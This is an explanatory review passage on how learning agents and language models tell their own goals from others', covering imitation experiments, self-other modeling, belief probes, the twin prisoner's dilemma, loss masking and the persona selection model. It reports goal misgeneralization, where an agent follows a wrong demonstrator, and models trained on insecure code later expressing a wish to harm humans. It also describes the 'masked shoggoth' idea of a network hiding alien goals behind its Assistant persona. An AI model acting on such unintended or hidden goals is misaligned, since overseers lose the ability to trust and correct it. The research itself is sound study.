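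Bhoopchand and colleagues measured fidelity in a task where both directions around the circle earn the same reward. The bot showed one direction, and in 1,000 trials every correct circuit the agent completed went the same way. This shows that information passed from bot to agent. It doesn't show whether the agent was copying for its own sake, because its reward gave it no reason to choose the other direction. It also doesn't show whether the agent remembered a path across the ground or the order of the colours. To find out, they suggest moving the spheres when the bot leaves.

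The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether the bot was present, and found a single unit, the "social neuron", whose activity clearly marked the bot's presence. The classifier did worse on an agent trained without the attention loss. A second unit, the "goal neuron", was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the bot was there and whether or not the sphere gave a reward. Despite its name, this unit doesn't represent the goal the agent is pursuing, and neither unit distinguishes the agent's own task from the bot's.

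### When the demonstrator is wrong

The agent didn't need to make that distinction in training, because the bot always demonstrated the order that earned the agent reward. The same was true of the teacher in the two rooms and the experts on the grid. "Earn my reward, using the expert as a guide" and "do what the expert does" led to nearly the same behaviour, so we can't tell from a high score which of the two an agent has learned. Ndousse and colleagues left the study of experts with different goals to future work.

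To separate following another agent from visiting the spheres in the right order, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the trained DeepMind agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards, so it could have noticed the losses. If it follows the bot through ten spheres and only the first is correct, it scores 1 − 9 = −8 points, whereas it would score 0 by standing still.

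The DeepMind team found the same fault. After the bot demonstrated a wrong route and left, the agent kept repeating it. In another test, the bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. The agent switched too, even though it had already been rewarded for the correct order in the same episode.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, although they rewarded only correct visits. They deliberately define a goal by the agent's behaviour, so the network doesn't have to represent one. The agent may have learned to follow its partner as an end in itself, or it may still be seeking its own reward and believe that its partner's route leads to reward, which was always true in training. The result is equally bad in both cases, but if the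 second explanation is right, a few unreliable partners in training might be enough to correct the belief.

### When the demonstrator wants something else

Borsa and colleagues ran an experiment in which teacher and learner had opposite rewards. Two fruits looked identical to the learner, but the teacher could tell them apart. One gave the learner +1 and the teacher −1, and the other did the reverse. A learner that imitated the teacher would get −1 each time, and one that picked at random would average 0. A learner with memory found the best solution, which was to see which fruit the teacher was heading for and take the other one for +1.

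This is the clearest case of an agent using another's goal as information while keeping its own. But the teacher's tastes were opposite to the learner's in every episode, so the learner could succeed with a fixed rule of going where the teacher didn't. That rule would fail with a teacher who liked the same fruit as the learner.

In a companion experiment, the agents now liked the same fruit, but neither could tell the fruits apart, so the teacher picked one at random. After eating, the teacher briefly turned one colour if the fruit was good and another if it was bad. The learner came to wait for this reaction and then go straight to the good fruit. It had to copy the teacher's choice in some episodes and reject it in others, so it couldn't follow a fixed rule and was relying on how the choice turned out.

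These results, together with those from the anti-expert, suggest that an agent can take over another's task even when it keeps its own reward. Training also has to include cases where following the other agent lowers the learner's reward. The DeepMind team proposes training with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone, but did not test this on its agent. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training fixed a similar fault in a different game, but they warn that designers can't easily foresee every kind of variety an agent will need.

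Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tried part of this remedy. Their agents get K attempts at each task, numbered from 0, and in attempt k they see the expert at any given step with probability

1 − k / (K − 1)

With five attempts, this falls from 1 to ¾, ½, ¼ and then 0. Cook and colleagues also corrupt the expert's private information, so the expert sometimes heads purposefully for the wrong place. They intend this to teach the agent that other agents can be mistaken. After training, the best agent of each generation becomes the expert for the next.

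The tasks were recalling a sequence of digits, visiting goals in a hidden order and finding short routes between cities whose positions the agent could not fully see. In each, performance rose over the generations and exceeded that of a single agent with the same total experience. Pure copying could not have produced this, because each generation would have been at best as good as the last. But the noisy expert was still attempting the learner's task, with some mistakes, so an agent trained this way has learned to doubt an expert's competence rather than to recognise that the expert has a different goal. In the main experiments the researchers also picked the best agent for the others to watch, so the learners didn't have to judge whom to learn from.

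### Recorded episodes in a language model's prompt

Language-model agents can learn from others by reading records of what they did. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a bank of complete episodes, each with its task description, observations and actions. The episodes can come from the agent itself, other agents or an expert program. When the agent has a task, the system finds the episodes most similar to the agent's current situation and inserts them into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Where the outcome is known, the prompt also separates successes from failures.

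The model then reads about several tasks, all in text. An agent told to heat an apple may read how another agent cleaned one. Ferraz and colleagues store the other agent's actions as assistant messages, the same form in which the model's own actions appear. Heating is marked as the model's own task by its place in the live conversation rather than among the retrieved examples.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 29.9% of the tasks unaided and 83.6% with retrieved episodes, both without further training. Fine-tuning it on the expert program's successful episodes raised its success rate to 94.1%, above the program's own 89.6%. Although this fine-tuning is pure imitation, the model isn't limited to the tasks in those episodes. Each episode begins with a description of its task, so the model learns to do whichever task is described to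 it, like the policies that take the goal as an input.

This kind of imitation works less well on new types of task, such as heating an object when the training episodes only covered cleaning. To address this, Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned the model with retrieved episodes in its prompt so that it would learn to use them. This substantially improved its success on types of task absent from training. The model often remained robust when the retrieved episodes were imperfect or did not quite match the task, and records of its own failed attempts sometimes helped.

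These success rates suggest that such a model can usually treat a recorded task as information, but they don't show why it sometimes fails. A model that should heat an apple may never find the microwave, or it may wash the apple because the agent in the retrieved record did. It has taken over the other agent's task only in the second case. An experimenter would have to check whether failed runs completed the recorded task instead to tell the two cases apart.

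## What can an agent learn about others from its own policy and choices?

An agent can also use what it knows about its own behaviour to interpret another agent's. If the red-block robot sees the other robot turn left, it can infer the other's goal by working out which goal would have made it turn left in the same position. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that do this. Such an agent runs its own goal and the other's through the same network, so it needs a way to distinguish the two goals.

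### One policy with two goal slots

Raileanu and colleagues call their method Self Other-Modeling. Two players move around a grid. Each sees the whole grid but not the other's goal, and they can't communicate. Each agent's policy takes three inputs:

π = f(s, z(self), z(other))

Here s is the map, which marks the acting player's position and the other player's position separately. The agent's own goal goes into z(self), and its current guess about the other's goal goes into z(other). Both slots use the same list of possible goals. An episode then runs as follows:

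1. The agent starts with a guess that gives every goal equal weight.
2. To act, it puts its own goal in the first slot and its best guess in the second, and draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
3. When the other player moves, the agent runs the same network with the slots swapped. It marks the other player as the acting one, puts its guess in the first slot and puts its own goal in the second. The output is what the agent itself would probably do in the other's position with that goal.
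4. The error is −log of the probability that this output gave to the other's actual move. The agent adjusts its guess to reduce the error, usually in ten small steps, and leaves the network's weights alone.
5. The new guess goes into the second slot for the agent's next action. The weights change only at the end of the episode, in response to the agent's own reward.

Suppose the other robot turns left. The agent's policy would turn left with probability 0.8 if it were fetching the blue block and 0.1 if it were fetching the red one. The errors are −log 0.8 = 0.22 for blue and −log 0.1 = 2.30 for red, so the adjustments move the guess towards blue.

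The slots act as self-tags. The label for "blue" is the same whoever has that goal, so only its slot shows whose goal it is. A first layer that receives all three inputs computes

h = g(W s + A z(self) + B z(other) + b)

where g is a simple function, W, A and B are weights, and b is a constant. If A and B were equal, the layer would receive only the sum of the two goals, and "red for me, blue for you" would look the same as the reverse. The engineers provide the two slots, and the network learns from reward what to do with each.

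As a simplification, the agent in step 3 enters its own true goal in place of the other player's guess at that goal.

### Three games

Raileanu and colleagues compared their agents with four alternatives. One was told the other player's true goal, so its performance served as an upper limit. Another had no model of the other player. The remaining two learned to predict the other player's next action, one within its policy network and one with a separate network, but neither inferred a goal.

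In the coin game, each player has a colour, and both receive the same reward at the end:

R = (coins in my colour)² + (coins in your colour)² − (coins in the third colour)²

A pair's reward depends only on how many coins of each colour the two agents collect together. A pair that collects four coins in each of its own colours and none in the harmful third colour earns 32, while a pair that collects four, two and two earns 16. The Self Other-Modeling agents earned more than every alternative except the agents that knew their partner's true goal, and they picked up clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. The two kinds of agent that only predicted their partner's actions did so correctly about half the time, but they collected about as many coins in the third colour as in their partner's, which suggests they could predict some of their partner's moves without being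 able to work out its goal.

This reward counts both players' colours equally, so an agent that confused its goal with its partner's would earn the same reward. The recipe game does penalise that mistake. Each player must gather three items for its own recipe, and there are only enough items for one player to finish. A player earns 1 for completing its recipe and loses 0.1 for each item it didn't need. Self Other-Modeling agents won about 75–80% of games against agents that did not infer goals, and lost 15–20%. They lost by a wide margin to agents that knew their opponent's goal.

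In the door game, a door stays open only while a player stands on its switch, which is on the opposite side of the grid. Both players earn 3 when either one reaches its goal, so one must give up its own goal and open the right door for the other. Raileanu and colleagues drew the players from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that agents could not specialise in one role and recognise partners who specialised in the other. Self Other-Modeling again did best on average among the agents that were not told the other player's goal, but by a smaller margin. An agent can recognise someone walking to a goal only after it has learned to walk to one itself, so the method works here only once each agent has learned both roles.

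Across the three games, the agents settled on the other player's true goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of these successes came within the first five steps. The agents took longer in the door game, which may explain their smaller advantage there.

### When the other agent is different

In Self Other-Modeling, an agent interprets the other player's behaviour as if the agent's own policy had produced it. This assumption was reasonable in these games because all players had the same possible moves and were scored in the same way.

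Suppose instead that the blue-block robot is too wide for the direct route and has to go past the red block. The red-block robot would have taken the direct route to the blue block, so it infers that the other robot's goal is the red block. Its observation and its model of itself are both correct, but it applies that model to a robot with a different body. Further adjustments make it more confident in the wrong goal.

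The agent also considers only goals on its list. If the other robot is looking for a charger and "recharge" isn't listed, the agent picks whichever listed goal fits best. An opponent that knew the method could exploit it by first walking towards an item it doesn't need.

Using a separate network to model the other player avoids assuming that the two players are similar, but that network has to learn the other player's behaviour from scratch. This approach did worse in the coin game. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners with different actions, rewards or strategies to future work. They also note that their method takes longer to train than the alternatives.

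### A character's beliefs inside a language model

Engineers gave these agents separate slots for self and other, but a language model has none for the people described in the text it processes. Researchers therefore look for an equivalent in its activations, the numbers it computes from that text. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a model's activations distinguish what a story character believes from what is true.

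In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." Each statement has one label for whether Noor would think it true and another for whether an all-knowing spectator would.

Zhu and colleagues recorded the activations of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. For each head, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form

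P(true) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the head's output, w and b are fitted to the labels, and σ turns any number into a probability. Probes on many heads could predict the spectator's label accurately. Most could not predict Noor's better than chance, but a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80%.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Zhu and colleagues altered the best heads' outputs while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table shows its accuracy on these questions, each of which had two possible answers.

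| Change to the activations | Character saw the event | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| In a random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true for the spectator" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the spectator" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The last change pushes the model towards answers that differ from the facts, which helps when the character missed the event and hurts when the character saw it, so some of the effect is a shift in bias. But average accuracy over the two versions also rose, from 0.64 to about 0.76, which would not happen if the model only gained accuracy on one version by losing as much on the other. The result was weaker in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy on characters who missed the event rose from 0.47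 to 0.74, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 0.37 to 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues describe these as representations of the beliefs of "self and others", but the "self" is the all-knowing spectator, whose label only records whether a statement is true in the story. A model that tracked the facts without representing itself would give the same result. Noor's story also gives the model no goal, body or role of its own. In the example of the two robots, the probes found a map of the room and a record of what another robot believes about it, but nothing marking the robot's own place on the map.

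An experimenter could look for a self-tag by having the model play a game in which it sees only part of what happens. The model's own belief would then sometimes differ from both the truth and its partner's belief, and the experimenter could probe for each of the three.

Later work has added detail but has not separated the model's own view from the facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as the omniscient reader and treats the finding as a distinction between self and other. It also reports that Bortoletto and colleagues found that belief representations improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. When they reworded prompts, representations of other people's beliefs changed even where the rewording should not have mattered, while the omniscient view stayed fairly stable.

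Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on questions about characters' beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7% by altering its activations. Activity linked to perceiving emotions also rose, and they conclude that emotional processing explains the gain, but the rise in this activity may not have caused it. Even the higher accuracy would be no better than guessing if the questions had two possible answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

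### Beliefs, photographs and program variables

A character's outdated belief resembles other outdated records. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane.
- Someone photographs the truck before it moves.
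- In the programming language Python, `b = a.copy()` makes b keep the old contents of a list when a changes, whereas `b = a` makes b change along with it.

Each kind had a matching case in which the record stayed up to date. For each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Sahin and colleagues took the head's output from one prompt, inserted it while the model processed the matching prompt, and measured how far the answer shifted. Heads in a band of middle layers affected whether the model treated the record as outdated, and mostly different heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

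Mostly the same middle-layer heads mattered for all three kinds of record. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for Python and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The signals were also partly interchangeable. Sahin and colleagues measured shifts in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. A signal taken from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits more than a random change did, compared with 20.9 for the belief task's own signal. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On Python questions, the belief signal had 36% of the effect of the Python signal.

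This weakens the case that such heads specifically represent other minds, because much of the same mechanism also handles photographs, which have no point of view. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional parts that deal only with beliefs.

Their tests also covered only one record at a time, so they can't show how a model keeps Alice's belief separate from Bob's. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues came closer in a study summarised by Sahin and colleagues, finding that a model links characters, objects and states, and puts matching identifiers on a stored piece of information and on the later point where the model has to use it. Such an identifier could mark a belief as Alice's, but Alice is a character in a story, not the model itself.

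### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent might also use its own choice to predict an action it can't see. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each copy cares only about its own payoff, which is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what the action would bring about. Neither copy can affect the other's choice, so the agent gives the other some probability c of cooperating and keeps it fixed:

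U(cooperate) = 3c

U(defect) = 5c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 + 4c

Defecting is better by 1 + c, whatever c is.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken it. Suppose the other agent matches its choice with probability q, whichever choice it makes:

U(cooperate) = 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

U(defect) = 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q > 5/7, or about 0.71. With q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If the other agent always matches (q = 1), cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1.

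Being a copy does not by itself make q high. Suppose both agents know that their program cooperates 60% of the time, and each makes an independent random draw. The other agent then cooperates with probability 0.6 whatever the first does, so evidential reasoning also favours defection.

A choice is evidence here only if the agent is uncertain about its own policy. Say it thinks its program is equally likely to cooperate 95% of the time or 5% of the time. If it finds itself cooperating, it becomes 95% sure that it has the cooperative program. The probability that its copy also cooperates is then

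0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

By symmetry, its copy would match a defection with the same probability. This is above 5/7, so evidential reasoning favours cooperation.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of reasoning into a general theory of agents. Agents in this theory weigh hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis describes how the agent itself behaves as well as how everything else does, so the agent predicts its own next action along with its next observation. An ordinary Bayesian agent weighs hypotheses only about its environment and treats its own policy as outside that environment.

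After a history h, the agent takes an action a and updates the weight w of each universe:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability of that action in universe λ, and ρ(a | h) is the average over all universes. Universes in which the agent would probably have acted differently lose weight. If other agents also behave differently in those universes, the agent's predictions about those agents change too. The calculation with the 95% and 5% programs is an example with two universes.

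How much the agent learns about others depends on its starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes the other agents, as

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

If S is 0 for every universe, knowing the policy reveals nothing about the environment. The agent then provably behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent that optimises against its environment, so it defects against its twin.

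They argue against such starting beliefs with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. A universe with two copies of one program takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different programs of similar complexity. They also prove that a standard way of weighting universes by description length always links the policy to the environment.

One of their examples shows how two copies could discover that they are alike. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially believes that its partner is a copy with probability α, and is otherwise an independent draw from the same population of possible players. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy, but 1 less against an independent player, whatever that player does. An agent should therefore cooperate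 once it believes its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose both have defected so far, and let m be the probability that a player drawn from the population would have done the same. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

which exceeds ½ when α > m / (1 + m). If α is 0.2, the agents start to cooperate once m falls below 0.25. But m can't fall below the share of players who would defect forever against a defector. If that share is 0.3, these agents never cooperate, even though they really are copies.

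The theory is supported by proofs rather than experiments, and no computer could run its ideal agents exactly. The agents all rely on the same idealised prediction device, which helps keep their predictions of one another consistent. Meulemans and colleagues warn that an agent that learns from its own actions can get stuck with a false belief. It may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe. It then never departs from that behaviour, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong.

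### Does this conflict with treating actions as interventions?

An agent following Ortega and colleagues' rule updates on what it observes but not on what it does, because otherwise it falls into self-delusion. Meulemans and colleagues describe the causal approach in the same terms but choose the alternative, in which the agent also updates on its own actions. The two positions appear to contradict each other.

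In the two-box game, an agent that updates on its own actions reaches the same answer as one that follows the intervention rule, provided its model of itself is accurate. Such an agent knows that it picks each box with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so its choice gives it no information about the prize's location, and the probability that it has picked the prize stays at ½. The learner in that game deluded itself because it used the better-informed expert's behaviour as the model of its own.

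The intervention rule gives the wrong forecast in the following variant of the game. Yesterday an exact copy of the learner received the same input and named a box, and the prize went into that box. If the learner's program makes no random draws, it will name the same box today and always find the prize. The intervention rule still predicts a prize only half the time, because it leaves out the program that produced both choices. If the learner and its copy independently choose at random with even odds, the correct forecast is ½ again.

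An action is therefore evidence about a hidden fact when something the agent doesn't yet know influenced both the action and the fact. Ortega and colleagues' training method is compatible with this, because their network learns to predict what follows its own actions. It could learn the link between its actions and the hidden fact if that link existed during training.

Both sides of the debate over the twin prisoner's dilemma can accept that exact copies always make the same choice and still disagree about whether to cooperate.

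The causal case for defecting depends on what would happen if only one agent's action changed. Suppose both copies decide to cooperate, but someone intercepts one copy's answer and changes it to "defect". The other copy still cooperates, and the first gets 5 instead of 3. By the time an agent chooses, it cannot influence its copy's choice, just as it cannot change the prize already in the box.

Choosing the action that would be the best news can also go wrong. If a robot usually calls for maintenance when it has a fault, a call is evidence of a fault. A robot that avoids bad news might stop calling and leave the fault unrepaired. An evidential decision theorist can reply that a robot that has already read its fault sensor learns nothing more about the fault by calling, so it should call. This reply works only if the robot can observe whatever prompts its actions.

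The case for evidential reasoning starts from the fact that nobody intercepts the answers. Two copies get 1 each if they reason causally and 3 each if they reason evidentially. With c = ½, causal reasoning gives cooperating an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting 3, but between exact copies cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1. Meulemans and colleagues accept that an agent outside the system it models is right to treat its actions as interventions. But they argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the system, and that ignoring what it reveals makes predictions worse.

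A causal theorist can answer that the cooperators did well because they faced cooperators, and that either one would have got 2 more by defecting. The same theorist could still recommend building agents that cooperate with their copies in this game, because an engineer who installs one program in both agents causes both choices.

When an agent considers an action it may not take, causal reasoning requires it to hold the other agent's choice fixed, while evidential reasoning requires it to hold the similarity between the agents fixed. Results from the game can't show which approach is right, because neither copy ever sees what would have followed from the action it didn't take. Data can show how often two agents make the same choice, and an agent needs that information to make good forecasts under either approach.

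### Language models told that they are alike

Language models respond to claims about how similar their partner is to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, told them how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

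Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as in causal decision theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and stopped cooperating at higher scores, which fits neither theory.

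Other models treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice, and most often assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a similarity of x, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3x and defecting a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when x is above 1/3. If the partner would otherwise make the opposite choice, the threshold is 5/7. A score of 50% therefore favours cooperation under the first assumption and defection under the second.

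Some models also cooperated without good evidence that their partner was similar to them. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B did so when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were only random noise. A random score gives a model no reason to expect its partner to match its choice, so it should not make cooperation more attractive, even by evidential reasoning.

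## How does a model trained on many people's text come to treat one character's task as its own?

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, each language model chose for one player and weighed that player's payoffs. Pretraining, the first stage of its training, had not taught it to favor anyone. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in books, news articles, code and forum threads. The writers and characters in these texts pursue different goals, and the model predicts the text better if it keeps track of who wants what.

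*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Neither character's goal is the model's own. The pretraining loss adds up −log p for every token, whoever produced it, so it gives neither character extra weight.

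Even a base model can respond like an assistant if its input looks like a record of an assistant's conversations. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant at the start of the input, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. But a base model can just as readily write the user's next message.

### Scoring one speaker

Developers then train the model further on conversations, in a stage called post-training. Loss masking makes one speaker special in this stage. The loss becomes

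L = −Σ m(t) × log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

where the mask m(t) is 1 for tokens that the assistant wrote and 0 for all others.

Suppose a user asks where the red block is. The assistant writes a search command, a database returns a list of shelves, and the assistant answers. The table gives made-up lengths and probabilities for these four messages.

| Message | Tokens | Probability of each token | Loss without mask | Mask | Loss with mask |
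|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 8 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's search | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Database's result | 10 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's answer | 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Total | 29 | | 39.3 | | 4.8 |

The mask removes the user's and the database's words from the loss, 88% of which would otherwise come from them, and leaves only the assistant's words. The other messages stay in the input, and the model can name the right shelf only if it uses the database's result. Training therefore still shapes how the model reads other speakers' messages, but no longer teaches it to write them.

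The model receives a role label with each message and learns to write an assistant's words after the assistant's label. It never receives the mask, which exists only in the training software.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, reversed this arrangement. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and trained base models to predict only the *user's* messages, given a short summary of what the user wanted. They then had a simulated assistant say it didn't know the answer to the user's question and ask the user for it. A model that answered had slipped into the assistant's role. Their larger model, UserLM-8b, stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. GPT-4o, an assistant model they had only instructed to play a user, did so 39% of the time.

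In a second test, the simulated assistant suggested doing something other than the user's goal. UserLM-8b kept to its original goal in 95% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the models differ in many other ways. But they show that a base model can learn either side of a conversation, and that telling an assistant to switch sides only partly overrides what it has learned. User models also predicted real users' messages better when they started from a base model than from a trained assistant.

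### Turning the mask off

When a model learns from example conversations, removing the mask so that it also learns to predict the user's prompts does little harm. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an average score of 38.7 with the prompts masked and 39.4 with them included. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues found that including prompts in the loss helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples, which they attribute to less overfitting. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that, across five models, a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt gave better results than a weight of zero.

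Reinforcement learning is different. There the training signal for each token is

m(t) × A × ∇ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

where A, the advantage, is positive if the attempt went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. The model writes a query, the software inserts three passages into the text, and the model continues. It earns a reward only if its final answer matches the correct one.

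A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on seven question sets with the retrieved passages masked and 0.343 without the mask. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it, although it did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven sets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a simulated one, reports a smaller difference on the same kind of test, with scores out of 100 of 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it.

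The formula suggests why the mask matters. If an attempt fails, A is negative, and an unmasked update lowers the probability the model assigns to the retrieved passage, even though the search engine did return it. If the attempt succeeds, the update rewards the model for a passage it didn't write. But authorship can't be the whole explanation, because masking still helped in *SSRL* (2025), where a model wrote its own "search results" from memory.

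Training a model to *predict* what a tool returns avoids this problem, because each update makes the model more likely to predict what happened. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Reward affected only the agents' own tokens, but a second loss, with a weight of 0.05, trained them to predict the terminal's output. On a test of 89 tasks with five attempts each, adding this loss raised the number of successful attempts from 12 to 23 for one model and from 23 to 48 for a larger one. A third model, which had already learned from expert examples, gained only one success. With a weight of 0.2, training could collapse, leaving agents that typed commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

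In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) changed only which parts of expert examples agents were trained to predict before reinforcement learning. Agents trained only on the expert's actions became worse than the base model at predicting the terminal's output. Training on the output too prevented this. After reinforcement learning, training on the output too had raised a smaller model's first-attempt success from 5.6% to 7.2%. It had lowered a larger model's from 12.3% to 11.0%, but increased the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%.

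The textbook-style guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) nevertheless treats masking tool output as an absolute rule, on the grounds that a model trained to predict search results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. Task scores can't rule this out, but in the terminal experiments the software always supplies the output, so the agent has no chance to invent it. Ortega and colleagues' training procedure also had the network predict observations while learning its actions from a separate signal. An agent can evidently benefit from learning to predict output that isn't its own, provided that it is rewarded only for what it produces itself.

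### The persona selection model

A mask determines which messages the model is trained to write, but many characters could have written those messages. A helpful answer might come from a kind expert, a bored employee or a swindler gaining someone's trust. Marks and colleagues propose that a pretrained model can simulate all such characters, which they call personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model and credit earlier writers with the basic idea.

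One strict version treats training as Bayesian updating. Each reply y to a message x is evidence about the character who wrote it:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

Suppose the model gives a malicious persona a probability of 0.01. A malicious programmer would leave a security hole in a piece of code half the time, and a helpful one once in a thousand times. After one example of such code, the probability of malice is

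(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

If the user had asked for insecure code and both personas were equally likely to comply, the probability would stay at 0.01. This is the same inference the spectator makes in the two-box game, except that the hidden fact is now which persona the assistant has.

Experiments fit this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later expressed a desire to harm humans, but the effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

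Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that makes little sense for a computer program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer. Studies of models' activations provide more direct evidence. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on harmful examples. Adjusting this feature could increase or reduce harmful behaviour. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to read from the activations of base models as from those of trained assistants.

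The theory has more difficulty explaining assistants' very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues answer that the model was trying to portray a competent character but lacked the ability. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour supports it, while other behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal. They also accept that post-training creates some new features, though these were under 1% of features in one study, and they consider the strict Bayesian version of the theory too strong.

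### Does the character account for everything?

If the Assistant is a character, its goals may not be the only ones that affect what the system does. Marks and colleagues discuss several possibilities:

- On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because this serves them.
- On the operating-system view, the network merely runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it.
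- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters, and the switching itself can serve a goal.
- On the actor view, another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part.
- On the narrative view, the network continues a whole story, whose plot could corrupt a helpful character who has no such plan.

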